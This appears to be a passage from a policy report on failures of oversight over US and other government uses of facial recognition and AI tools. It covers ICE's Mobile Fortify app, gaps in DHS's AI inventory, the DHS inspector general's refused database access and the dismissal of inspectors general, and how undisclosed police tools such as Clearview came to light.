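| Privacy impact assessment | A fuller assessment, normally public | Relied on assessments of older systems |
| System of records notice | A public notice about the records, with at least 30 days for comment on a new use | Relied on notices for older systems |
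| AI impact assessment | An assessment before deploying high-impact AI, with a transition period until April 3, 2026 | ICE listed it as "in-progress" in January 2026 |

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a system of records notice if its staff can look people up by name, number or photograph. In the notice, the agency must describe whose records it keeps, how it uses them and how it stores them.

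Biometric Update reports that the privacy officers completed the threshold form in February 2025, while EPIC gives the date as May 12, eight days before the launch. WIRED described a hasty approval in May, which fits EPIC's date better.

The officers wrote on the form that the app was "privacy sensitive" and required both a privacy impact assessment and a records notice, but they also judged the existing documents sufficient. Biometric Update treats this as a contradiction, but the two statements are compatible if an older assessment covers the app, so the dispute is about whether one does.

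ICE has pointed to its 2019 assessment of the Enforcement Integrated Database, which it uses to manage arrests and deportations. That assessment covered taking biometrics from people under investigation or subject to removal. But in an email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, ICE told its officers to use Mobile Fortify on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". Because the assessment covered people ICE already knew, it is a poor guide to the risks of scanning strangers.

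The agencies should have published a new assessment of the face matching, although ICE has a better argument on this point because CBP had already assessed its matching service for travellers. Those older assessments do not fit this use. A traveller at passport control expects an identity check and has a passport ready if the software makes a mistake, but someone walking down the street may not be carrying any identification.

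ICE launched the app in May 2025 without an AI impact assessment, but the deadline for completing one had not yet passed. WIRED noted that a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) had told agencies to assess high-impact AI before deploying it. The memorandum also gave them a year to comply.

ICE still listed "pre-deployment testing" as in progress eight months after deployment, which is harder to explain. It said it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models because CBP owned them. CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring for the same app, while ICE was still developing its own. ICE also had no finished process for people to appeal a result, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

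### The end of central review

WIRED reported from internal records that the quick approval was possible because DHS had earlier dismantled its centralized privacy reviews and quietly removed department-wide limits on facial recognition. A former lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, oversaw both changes. He had contributed to Project 2025, the institute's plan for a conservative administration, and now holds a senior privacy post at DHS.

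Without central review, the decision fell to privacy officers who worked for the agencies that wanted the app. This fits the prediction that internal privacy offices fail when agency leaders have decided to go ahead. But here, if WIRED is right, an official responsible for privacy helped remove the obstacle.

Directive 026-11, which DHS issued in September 2023, set the limits on facial recognition. It forbade staff from using a face identification as the "sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement. Under that rule, an ICE agent would not have been allowed to treat a match as definitive and act on it without other evidence.

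DHS did not make clear whether the directive still applied. In November 2025, the 25 organizations asked the chief privacy officer, Roman Jankowski, to confirm its status. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, had a similar concern. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* summarizes the board's point that if DHS can't say whether a policy is in force, neither its staff nor its overseers can know what it allows.

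In July 2026, EPIC and three US citizens sued DHS for rescinding the directive and a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps. Under the 2016 policy, an app that collected biometrics and location data would normally need a full privacy impact assessment, and people would be notified when it collected their data. The privacy officers referred to this policy on the Mobile Fortify form, according to Biometric Update, but agents do not notify people when they scan them.

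In March 2025, DHS also moved to lay off nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which Schlanger had once run, saying that the office obstructed immigration enforcement. The Oversight Board could not easily make up for the lost oversight, because it had lost much of its membership during President Trump's second term.

DHS has given few direct answers about the app. In October 2025 it told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed that agents were using Mobile Fortify. In the inventory, DHS argues that the app helps agents in the field, who often have little information about a person and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. That is a good reason to build the app, but it does not explain why the agencies could not assess it first.

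ICE's own privacy officers reviewed Mobile Fortify and approved it, and nothing in these accounts suggests that ICE hid the app from them. The agencies failed to give the public the assessment this use required, and DHS then openly refused to discuss the tool.

### Letters, lawsuits and 100,000 scans

The public learned about Mobile Fortify five weeks after its launch, when 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* described leaked ICE emails on June 26, 2025. The outlet later obtained the threshold form through a freedom of information request.

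By early February 2026, ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times, according to WIRED, or nearly 400 times a day on average. Agents had scanned people they were looking for, but also US citizens, protesters and people observing arrests. They also used the app in Operation Metro Surge, an immigration campaign in Minnesota involving thousands of agents (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*).

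Nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE's acting director in September 2025, asking him to stop using the app and explain the agency's policies on it. The 25 organizations made the same demand two months later and asked DHS to release any privacy analysis it had done. Democrats on the House homeland security committee demanded records, Biometric Update reported, and members of Congress introduced bills to ban or restrict the technology. But Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could not issue subpoenas or pass a ban on their own.

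Unlike the letter writers, judges can order the agencies to stop. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 over immigration operations in their area, and their complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), challenges, among other things, what the plaintiffs call a "Biometric Scanning Policy". They argue that the law lets DHS collect biometrics inside the country only after it has begun proceedings to remove someone. Agents now scan people first to find out whether there is any ground to detain them, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

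In March, the government asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Sara Ellis scheduled a ruling for July 30. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) still listed the case as ongoing in November.

In the other suit, EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that DHS secretly adopted a policy of recording people who watch or protest against immigration arrests. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, says a Border Patrol agent approached her and said he had "facial recognition". His remark does not establish which app he was using or whether he scanned her.

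The Privacy Act generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their free speech rights, unless the records are pertinent to authorized law enforcement. The plaintiffs also allege that DHS used its records to cancel observers' memberships in programs that speed up airport and border checks. If they are right, a scan that leads to no arrest can still have consequences much later. The plaintiffs want the court to declare the alleged policy unlawful and stop DHS from following it.

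### The version for local police

DHS has also extended face scanning to local police. Under 287(g) agreements, named after a section of immigration law, local officers can do some of the work of immigration agents. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched Mobile Identify, an app for these officers. After scanning a face, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go.

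A privacy threshold analysis on ICE's website, in a file named "developerPrivacyPolicy", describes an app very similar to Mobile Fortify, called the ICE Task Force Module. The module searches more than 250 million images and records, and the officer receives a message either not to detain the person for ICE or to request more information using a reference code. The two names may refer to the same app, and Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* identifies the module as Mobile Fortify.

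ICE's privacy office approved this form on September 25, 2025, one day after the launch date written on it. The staff who filled it in also described the app as still in development, so the launch date may have been a planned one that slipped. The privacy office again relied on assessments of older systems, which it judged "sufficient currently." It approved the app for three years, unless the app's collection or use of personal data changes.

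Cox (2026) reported on June 5, in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, that ICE's plan could give more than a thousand local agencies access to the app. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some officers already had it. It is unclear how ICE will train them, who will audit their searches, or whether their departments must disclose that they use the app. City councils could face the same problem as in New Orleans, where police used a face-matching system that the city did not own.

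### What the AI inventory revealed

DHS published its 2025 AI use-case inventory on January 28, 2026. It listed more than 200 active uses, most commonly in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The entries on Mobile Fortify gave the launch date, classed the app as high-impact and named the supplier as NEC, the Japanese company whose software Europol also bought. They also confirmed that ICE had not finished most of the required safeguards, three months after DHS had refused to discuss its methods.

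However, 404 Media had exposed the app seven months before it appeared in the inventory. DHS had also updated the inventory in July 2025, after the launch and the leak, but did not list Mobile Fortify until January. The July update may have covered only older uses, so the omission does not prove that DHS broke the inventory rule.

In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was an improvement on GAO's earlier findings. For fiscal year 2022, GAO had found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. In 2024 GAO found that DHS did not check whether the tools it listed as AI were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity tools on the list was not.

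But an agency can fill in every required field without completing any safeguards, because "in-progress" is an acceptable answer. GAO's finding did not show whether any of the tools were accurate.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the public still could not assess the risks of particular systems. They also accused DHS and ICE of falling short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Their first criticism is compatible with GAO's finding, because GAO checked whether DHS had supplied the required information, while they examined what a reader could learn from it.

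ICE's revised entry on Mobile Fortify supports them. In a June 12 update, ICE reported that it now had "sufficient monitoring protocols", but it published no monitoring results. Readers of the inventory also can't trace what happens to a scan once it reaches CBP, because DHS does not explain how its databases connect, as Biometric Update noted in *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

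DHS can also keep a tool on the list while exempting it from the safeguards. In January it classed 51 active uses as high-impact. It decided that another 46 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are, and so exempted almost half of the 97 uses.

One of the exempt tools is ELITE, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, which helps ICE officers find addresses in criminal records and warrants. DHS argues that ELITE's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision because the tool only supplies addresses, which officers check before deciding what to do. DHS did not make this argument for Mobile Fortify, which it still listed as deployed and high-impact in its June update.

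DHS published its updated entries months after the April 3 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguards. ICE may have finished its work on Mobile Fortify in time and published the result late, or it may have kept using the app after the deadline without the required safeguards. A waiver could have made such use lawful, but DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

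The update also changed several other entries:

- ICE reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards.
- CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described.
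- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. In January it had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

DHS deserves some credit for the last of these, since agencies have to publish their lists only once a year. Without the revision, the public would have continued to think the translation tool was not in use.

### Tools that never reach the list

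DHS is also allowed to leave some tools out of the inventory, because OMB's rules do not cover AI in national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work and classified information. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the department's 2024 list had 198 uses and did not include classified tools.

*The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes the scope of DHS's list even more narrowly, limiting it to "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses. Police tools are often unclassified, but an agency can easily call one sensitive by arguing that suspects might learn how to avoid it. By that reasoning, DHS could have left out Mobile Fortify.

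The DHS inspector general, who has also been auditing the department's biometric data, found 66 AI uses that the department had listed in its internal inventory but left out of its public one without formal justification. Some of these omissions may have been lawful, but outsiders could not have questioned any of them because only people with access to the internal inventory could tell that the public one was incomplete.

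## The Homeland Security inspector general who was refused access to databases

The Homeland Security inspector general's staff needed the department's internal AI inventory to find the 66 uses missing from the public one. The department has also refused them access to databases. *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2026), a letter that Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Congress on March 2, 2026, describes 11 such refusals. The letter concerns records in general and does not mention AI, but auditors need many of the same records to find out how agents use an AI tool and what happens to the people it singles out.

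### The right to records and its two exceptions

Most of the rules in the earlier cases required an agency to report to an overseer. The Inspector General Act of 1978 instead gives Cuffari's office a right of access to all records and information that relate to the department's programs and operations.

There are two exceptions. Congress can limit the right by statute, but the statute must expressly refer to the inspector general and restrict his access, so an ordinary secrecy law is not enough. The secretary of homeland security can also restrict access or end a project if the work involves national security, intelligence, counterterrorism or similarly sensitive matters. The permitted reasons include preventing "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States", which could cover a great deal.

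A secretary who uses this power must put her reasons in writing, and the inspector general must then tell the president and Congress whether he agrees. Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator from Illinois, wrote that no secretary had used the power since the department was created more than two decades ago.

According to Cuffari, the department relied on neither exception when it refused his requests. Its general counsel cited no statute limiting the office's access, and Kristi Noem, then the secretary, did not invoke her power. An informal refusal can hold up an audit just as well as a formal one, without requiring the department to give reasons that Congress will see.

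### The 11 denials

Cuffari's list includes CBP, ICE and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. It also includes the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which links the department to the other US intelligence agencies.

| What the inspector general's staff wanted | Requested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Integrated Database, on immigration enforcement | About 2015 | ICE revoked access in November 2025 |
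| BorderStat, on border crossings and inspections | January 2025 | CBP refused direct access |
| A counterintelligence database, for a criminal investigation | April 2025 | The intelligence office blocked access |
| TECS, on border screening | May 2025 | CBP refused access |
| A database of people eligible for classified information | May 2025 | The department revoked standing access in September |
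| Secure Flight, on air passengers | July 2025 | TSA supplied extracts only |
| Unified Immigration Portal, on arrests, detentions and releases | August 2025 | CBP offered predefined extracts only |
| A restricted intelligence program, for a review of Secret Service intelligence | September 2025 | The intelligence office refused a final admission step |
| The same counterintelligence database, for an audit | September 2025 | The intelligence office blocked access |
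| Integrated Decision Support, an ICE system | September 2025 | ICE refused access |
| A restricted intelligence program, for a criminal investigation | October 2025 | The intelligence office refused a final admission step |

Cuffari considered the worst case to be a criminal investigation that another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join in early 2025. The department proposed conditions that would have required his investigators to reveal details to people who might be connected to the suspects. In July it promised access once the director of national intelligence authorized it. The office obtained that authorization on September 5, but the department's intelligence staff still refused access.

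The restricted programs belonged to intelligence agencies outside the department, and those agencies had already approved the inspector general's staff. The staff needed only an "indoctrination", which Cuffari called a purely ministerial step. One refusal delayed a review prompted by the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. His own administration had little obvious reason to obstruct that review, so at least some of the refusals may have come from offices protecting their systems in general rather than trying to hide a particular finding.

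Disputes over access also began before Noem took office. CBP received the BorderStat request on January 10, 2025, ten days before Trump's second term. The Washington Times (2024) reported a complaint by two Republicans, Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Barry Loudermilk, that every half-yearly report from the inspector general since September 2021 had documented access problems. Reports from October 2016 to March 2021 generally had not. Grassley and Loudermilk (2024) sent their complaint to Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's homeland security secretary. But the two cases on Cuffari's list in which the department took away his staff's existing access both date from autumn 2025.

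### What auditors lose when they get an extract

Losing access to the Enforcement Integrated Database, the arrest and deportation system whose privacy assessment ICE had cited for Mobile Fortify, was probably the more damaging of those two losses. The inspector general's staff had used it for about ten years in numerous audits and inspections. They also searched it for signs of trouble to decide what to audit next. ICE revoked their access on November 19, 2025, at CBP's request. Cuffari's list does not give CBP's reason.

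Auditors most need direct access to databases for risk analysis. Suppose an auditor compares how long ICE's field offices hold people after an arrest and notices that one office holds them twice as long as the rest. She now has a reason to open an audit, even though nobody has complained and the office's managers may think their figures are normal. If she could only request extracts, she would have to suspect a problem with detention times before she asked for the right data.

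An extract can also mislead an auditor who knows what to ask for. In a hypothetical example, ICE's records flag 150 people arrested in one month as possible US citizens. An auditor asks for the citizenship cases, and an ICE analyst sends her only the records of the 60 people who officers later confirmed were citizens. She can check every record against its case file and find no errors, but she can't tell from the extract that another 90 people were flagged. The analyst may simply have understood the request differently. With direct access, the auditor could have run the search both ways and seen the gap.

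Cuffari's office said it could not validate the information in the extracts TSA gave it from Secure Flight. Without direct access to BorderStat, auditors could not independently judge whether CBP's data was complete or reliable. The extracts CBP offered from its immigration portal were even more restrictive, because they limited auditors to data chosen in advance and kept them from spotting emerging trends.

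An auditor without direct access can partly make up for it by asking for total counts or by watching the agency's analyst run the search. These methods work best when she already has a specific question. Direct access also has limits, because a database contains only what staff put into it. In New Orleans, a search of police reports would have missed most of the face matches because officers had left them out. Standing access to files on millions of people also creates a security risk, so an agency can reasonably ask to log the auditors' searches.

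### The department's case

Cuffari wrote to Noem on December 19, 2025, asking for help with the denials. James Percival, the department's general counsel, answered on January 30 that he wanted further justification for the requests under a test with "six distinct variables". He also wrote that the office was seeking "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to all the department's systems, and raised the prospect of "fishing expeditions", or searches with no clear purpose.

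Noem made a similar argument to the House Judiciary Committee on March 4. She said Cuffari could see anything in the department if he supplied a scoping memo, which sets out what a review will cover. But she said he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing". The department later told The Hill that it required these memos for classified databases, and that other intelligence agencies owned much of the information on its classified servers. The Hill's story appears in QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he’s been ‘systematically obstructed’* (2026).

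Cuffari called the six-variable test "manufactured and confusing" and said it did not come from the Inspector General Act. Before every audit, his office already told the relevant part of the department in writing about the audit's subject, scope and objective. He denied asking for unlimited access to every system and said that rummaging through records without a clear purpose would be an abuse of his authority.

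Criminal investigations differ from audits because a scoping memo could warn a suspect. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, told The Hill that he gave advance notice of audits but had never heard of an inspector general providing a scoping memo for an investigation. He accepted that Homeland Security might be able to restrict access to classified information.

The argument about classified information is weak where another agency owned the data and had approved the request. It also doesn't explain why ICE closed a database of immigration arrests that auditors had used for a decade.

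Percival's concern about open-ended searches has more substance than Cuffari acknowledged. Cuffari's office wanted the immigration portal for general risk assessments, not for one audit with a defined scope. He also defended standing access to the database of people eligible for classified information, because separate requests cause delay and can reveal who is under investigation. He wanted to search some systems, though not all, without explaining each search beforehand, and routine inspection of this kind is hard to do any other way.

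Cuffari still has the better legal argument, because neither of the Act's exceptions covers a request that an agency considers too broad. The department's best response might be that the Act entitles him to records but not to log in to its databases, so it can comply by handing over copies. That argument would not cover the systems for which it provided neither copies nor database access.

Unlike the forces that used Clearview without telling anyone, the department openly refused access. Percival put his conditions in writing, and his assistant asked Cuffari to include the letter in any complaint to Congress. But Percival also tried to discourage a complaint, writing that reporting the dispute would be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation to Congress", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Announces Investigation of Potential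 Obstruction of DHS Inspector General’s Oversight*. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, called this a threat and told the committee's Democratic staff to investigate.

### Reminders of a power nobody had used

Percival had also repeatedly reminded Cuffari's office that the secretary could end its projects, Duckworth wrote on February 5. Percival then asked for a list of every open audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal ones. Duckworth called the reminders an implied threat and suspected they were why the office had not quickly opened an investigation after Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a US citizen.

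Percival replied that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt any investigation. He said he wanted the list so Noem could judge whether it might ever be appropriate to use her power.

A secretary needs to know about a project before deciding whether it endangers national security, but that does not explain why Noem needed to know about all of them, since the power covers only sensitive subjects. Duckworth's suspicion about the Pretti case is harder to support. On the day she wrote, the office announced eight reviews of immigration enforcement, including one of how ICE investigates allegations of excessive force, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE, CBP* (2026). An office too frightened to examine the use of force would probably not have announced that review.

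In 2024 a committee made up mostly of other inspectors general found that Cuffari had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, mainly over an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications. It recommended action "up to and including removal", but President Biden did not discipline him, as Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026) recounts. These findings are a reason to check his account carefully, but the central dispute does not depend on his word alone, because the department itself said it would not open classified systems to him without a memo.

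### A new secretary and two biometric audits

Cuffari could not order the department to restore his access, so his main remedy was to tell Congress. A spending law had required him to report access problems. He acknowledged that the requirement had technically lapsed but said he had an "inherent obligation" to report them anyway.

Noem's fellow Republican Thom Tillis, a senator who was not seeking re-election, responded to the letter at a hearing the next day. He called the denials "stonewalling" and said he would slow down Senate business until the department answered his questions. Markwayne Mullin, a former Republican senator, replaced Noem later that month. The letter may have added to the pressure on her, but Tillis had also criticized her over disaster spending and federal agents' killing of two people in Minneapolis.

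In Just Security's *How Secretary Mullin Can Reform DHS*, two lawyers for whistleblowers put restoring the inspector general's independence first on their list of reforms. It is unclear whether Mullin reopened the databases. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the dispute runs to June 25, 2026, and records no restoration of access. Mullin said in June that he had not been briefed on the details of the inspector general's several active investigations, according to the Miami Herald, whereas Noem had requested a list of all of them.

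Meanwhile, the office was also short of money. During a partial government shutdown, it paused about 85% of its audits and reviews, NBC News reported in April. Criminal investigators kept working without pay. The office announced new reviews in June, and in July it began examining how the department had reassigned senior staff under Noem, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff under Noem*.

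One of the eight reviews announced in February is directly relevant to AI tools. Two Virginia senators, Mark Warner and Tim Kaine, had asked whether the department's purchases for immigration enforcement broke privacy law. Cuffari (2026) replied that his office had announced an audit on February 4. The auditors would examine how the department collects biometric and other personal data for immigration enforcement, and whether it manages, shares and secures the data lawfully. The announcement of the reviews gave no completion dates. The audit could cover face scans by immigration agents, but the auditors will need records from ICE and CBP, the agencies responsible for five of the 11 denials.

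Auditors who examined facial recognition at airports in autumn 2026 found that a vendor could extract identity images without the agency's knowledge. The finding does not show that the vendor took any images, but if it had, the agency would not have known to report it, and an extract from the agency's own files might have looked normal. To find such a weakness, an auditor has to examine what the system allows its users to do, as well as what the agency thinks they have done.

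### Inspectors general who lost their jobs

Cuffari, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, kept his post when the president dismissed inspectors general at other agencies on January 24, 2025. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed, case-specific reasons that the law required. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked him for both, but a judge noted months later that he had not responded, according to CBS News.

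The judge, Ana Reyes, ruled on September 24, 2025, in a lawsuit by eight of those dismissed. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that she called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law when he removed 17 inspectors general. But she did not reinstate them, because she found that losing a 30-day notice period had not caused irreparable harm. (The Congressional Research Service's count of 18 may include Paul Martin of the US Agency for International Development, whom Trump dismissed that February.)

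Government lawyers had argued that the limits on removal violated the president's constitutional powers. Reyes postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The court has since held that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates". It is still unsettled which officials that includes. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a later ruling that upheld protections for some lower-ranking officers. The inspectors general have a narrower claim than the commissioner did, because the law protecting them only delays a removal and requires reasons for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists their case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, as ongoing.

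Inspectors general who are refused records can do little except complain, and complaining may put their jobs at risk. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress on May 23, 2025, that the department was denying her office documents and staff interviews. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites press reports that Joe Allen, who oversaw the federal housing finance regulator, was about to send Congress a similar letter when Trump dismissed him in November. The timing suggests a connection, but Trump also dismissed many inspectors general who had made no such complaint, and Cuffari was still in office four months after sending his letter.

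Some of the replacements have close ties to the officials they audit. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to its secretary. An inspector general with such ties might be refused less often because they ask for less, so a fall in reported denials would not prove that access had improved.

*From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) found that inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Political pressure is only one possible cause. Pasternak calculated that the inspectors general's offices had lost about 12% of their staff since 2024. Cuffari's office shrank from 795 people to 700, and the lapse in Homeland Security's funding began during the same half-year.

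In September 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that agencies had withheld records from it too. The records concerned DOGE, the cost-cutting team Trump created at the start of his second term. An auditor outside the executive branch is better protected from dismissal but still depends on agencies for records.

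## How the undisclosed tools came to light

Cuffari knew which databases he wanted to access, but in most of the other cases, the people who should have been notified did not know which tool to ask about until someone else named it.

Sweden had a case similar to the Clearview trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A few Swedish police employees used the software without authorization between autumn 2019 and March 3, 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish police fined for unlawful use of facial-recognition app*. News reports prompted the data protection authority, now called IMY, to announce that it would question the police, the coast guard and the migration agency. At the time, it knew of no Swedish authority that used Clearview, according to IAPP's *Swedish DPA launches investigation into use of Clearview AI*. IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app* reports that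 the police had skipped a legally required impact assessment and that IMY fined them 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000).

The table compares cases in which an agency used a tool, or a feature of one, before the body it was supposed to notify knew about it. It leaves out Homeland Security's databases, because nobody had hidden their existence, and the face searches in GAO's survey, because most of the agencies kept no records of when their staff began them. The last column shows whether the body that should have been notified had a working way to search the agency's systems at the time, regardless of what the law might have allowed.

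| Case | Body owed notice | What brought it to light | Time from first use | Could that body search the systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify, US | The public, through a new privacy assessment | Leaked emails, in the press | 5 weeks | No |
| Clearview, New Zealand | Police leadership and the privacy commissioner | Journalists' records request | About 3 months | No |
| Clearview, Canada | Federal privacy commissioner | Press reports of a stolen client list | About 4 months | No |
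| Clearview, Australia | The force's own privacy staff | Press reports based on leaked records | A few months | No, the force kept no access logs |
| Clearview, Sweden | The police authority, through an impact assessment | Press | Up to 6 months | No |
| Dutch army data centre | Defence minister and data protection officer | Newspaper | 8 months | No, the pandemic prevented a planned inspection |
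| Europol's models for EncroChat messages | EDPS | Europol asked for advice | Under a year | Only systems it knew about |
| Robot dog's added features, New York | The public and the city council | Inspector general's annual audit | About 1 year | No |
| Live face alerts, New Orleans | City council | Press, using records requests | About 2 years | No |
| Europol's forensic network | EDPS | Europol's data protection officer | At least 3 years | Only systems it knew about |
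| Europol's "Pressure Cooker" | EDPS | Leaked emails and former staff, in the press | At least 6 years | Only systems it knew about |
| Canadian intelligence data centre | Federal Court | Another overseer's published report | Nearly 10 years | No |

Journalists exposed eight of the 12 cases, and at least half came to light within about eight months. But the four Clearview trials were hardly separate discoveries. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2021) traces Clearview's notoriety to a New York Times investigation in January 2020, and the theft of Clearview's client list followed within weeks. If the four trials count as one discovery, journalists exposed five of nine.

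The tools that took longest to discover were all used inside closed systems. Europol's analysts and Canada's intelligence officers worked with data on their own networks, where no passer-by could notice a camera and no defendant would see the tool mentioned in a police report. This fits the prediction that such tools come to light through insiders or other overseers. The Clearview trials came to light within months, which counts against the prediction that free trials escape notice for longer than purchases. However, a thief and some reporters exposed those trials, and no overseer could have counted on either.

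New York was the only case in which a routine audit uncovered the tool, a robot that the police had already shown to the press. Across the 12 cases, no body that should have been notified of a tool found it by searching for it.

### The tools missing from the table

The table includes only tools that have been discovered, so it makes detection look faster than it is and overrepresents the kinds of tool that outsiders are good at finding.

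Suppose agencies hide 100 tools. Fifty leave public traces, such as cameras or court papers, and each year outsiders find half of those still hidden. The other 50 run inside closed systems, and each has a 5% chance of being discovered each year. After two years, people will have found about 37 of the visible tools and five of the closed ones. Of the 58 tools still hidden, about 45 would be in closed systems. But someone who studied only the 42 discovered tools would see public traces in nearly nine out of ten, and might wrongly conclude that agencies seldom hide tools in closed systems.

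The same problem affects judgments about motive. Most of the evidence in these cases points to carelessness, narrow readings of the rules or internal confusion. Deliberate deception is plausible in a few cases but has not been proved in any. But officials who set out to deceive an overseer probably keep fewer records and tell fewer colleagues than officials who never thought to notify one, so their cases are less likely to be discovered and reported.

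A full count reduces this bias because it includes tools that have not attracted attention. GAO came closest by asking every agency in its survey the same questions, though the answers depended on what agencies knew about their own staff. The Homeland Security inspector general compared the department's internal and public AI inventories, which gave a full count of the tools the department had recorded. The comparison found 66 unjustified omissions, a large number compared with the roughly 200 uses on the department's recent public lists.

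### A known tool with an undisclosed fault

Overseers can know that a tool exists without knowing what is wrong with it. British police can compare a suspect's picture with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office bought the face-matching software, which comes from a company called Cognitec.

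In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the facial recognition software was biased. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, commissioned by the Home Office, found that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the confidence threshold, the similarity score a photo must reach before the software returns it. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and a month later the council restored the old threshold.

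A higher threshold removes weak candidates whether they are right or wrong, so the forces may have lost some real suspects. At the setting police used, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person's photo was in the database, so changing the setting could barely raise that rate but could lower it a lot. But many of the lost leads were probably worthless. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 face searches in Scotland, or about 2%. That figure includes searches of a second database, of child abuse images, so the comparison is rough.

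The council's lead official for the database said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reported. The official also pointed to reissued training and guidance. The Home Office says that trained staff check every result and that nobody acts on a match alone. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

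The public learned of the bias on December 4, 2025, when the Home Office published the test results on the same day as a consultation on new facial recognition laws. It wrote that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey noted that at certain settings the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not say which threshold setting was in use.

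The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, learned of the bias about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, dated December 5, 2025, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had become aware of the bias "last week". She called it disappointing "that we had not previously been told about this", given the ICO's regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies.

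Keaney did not name a rule that the police or the Home Office had broken. The duty the Home Office cites requires public bodies to consider equality in their decisions, not to send test results to a regulator. It therefore seems more likely that no rule required them to notify the regulator than that they broke one, and nothing in Keaney's statement suggests that anyone lied to her office. But it's hard to believe that officials who dealt regularly with a data protection regulator thought it would not care about racial bias in a national police database.

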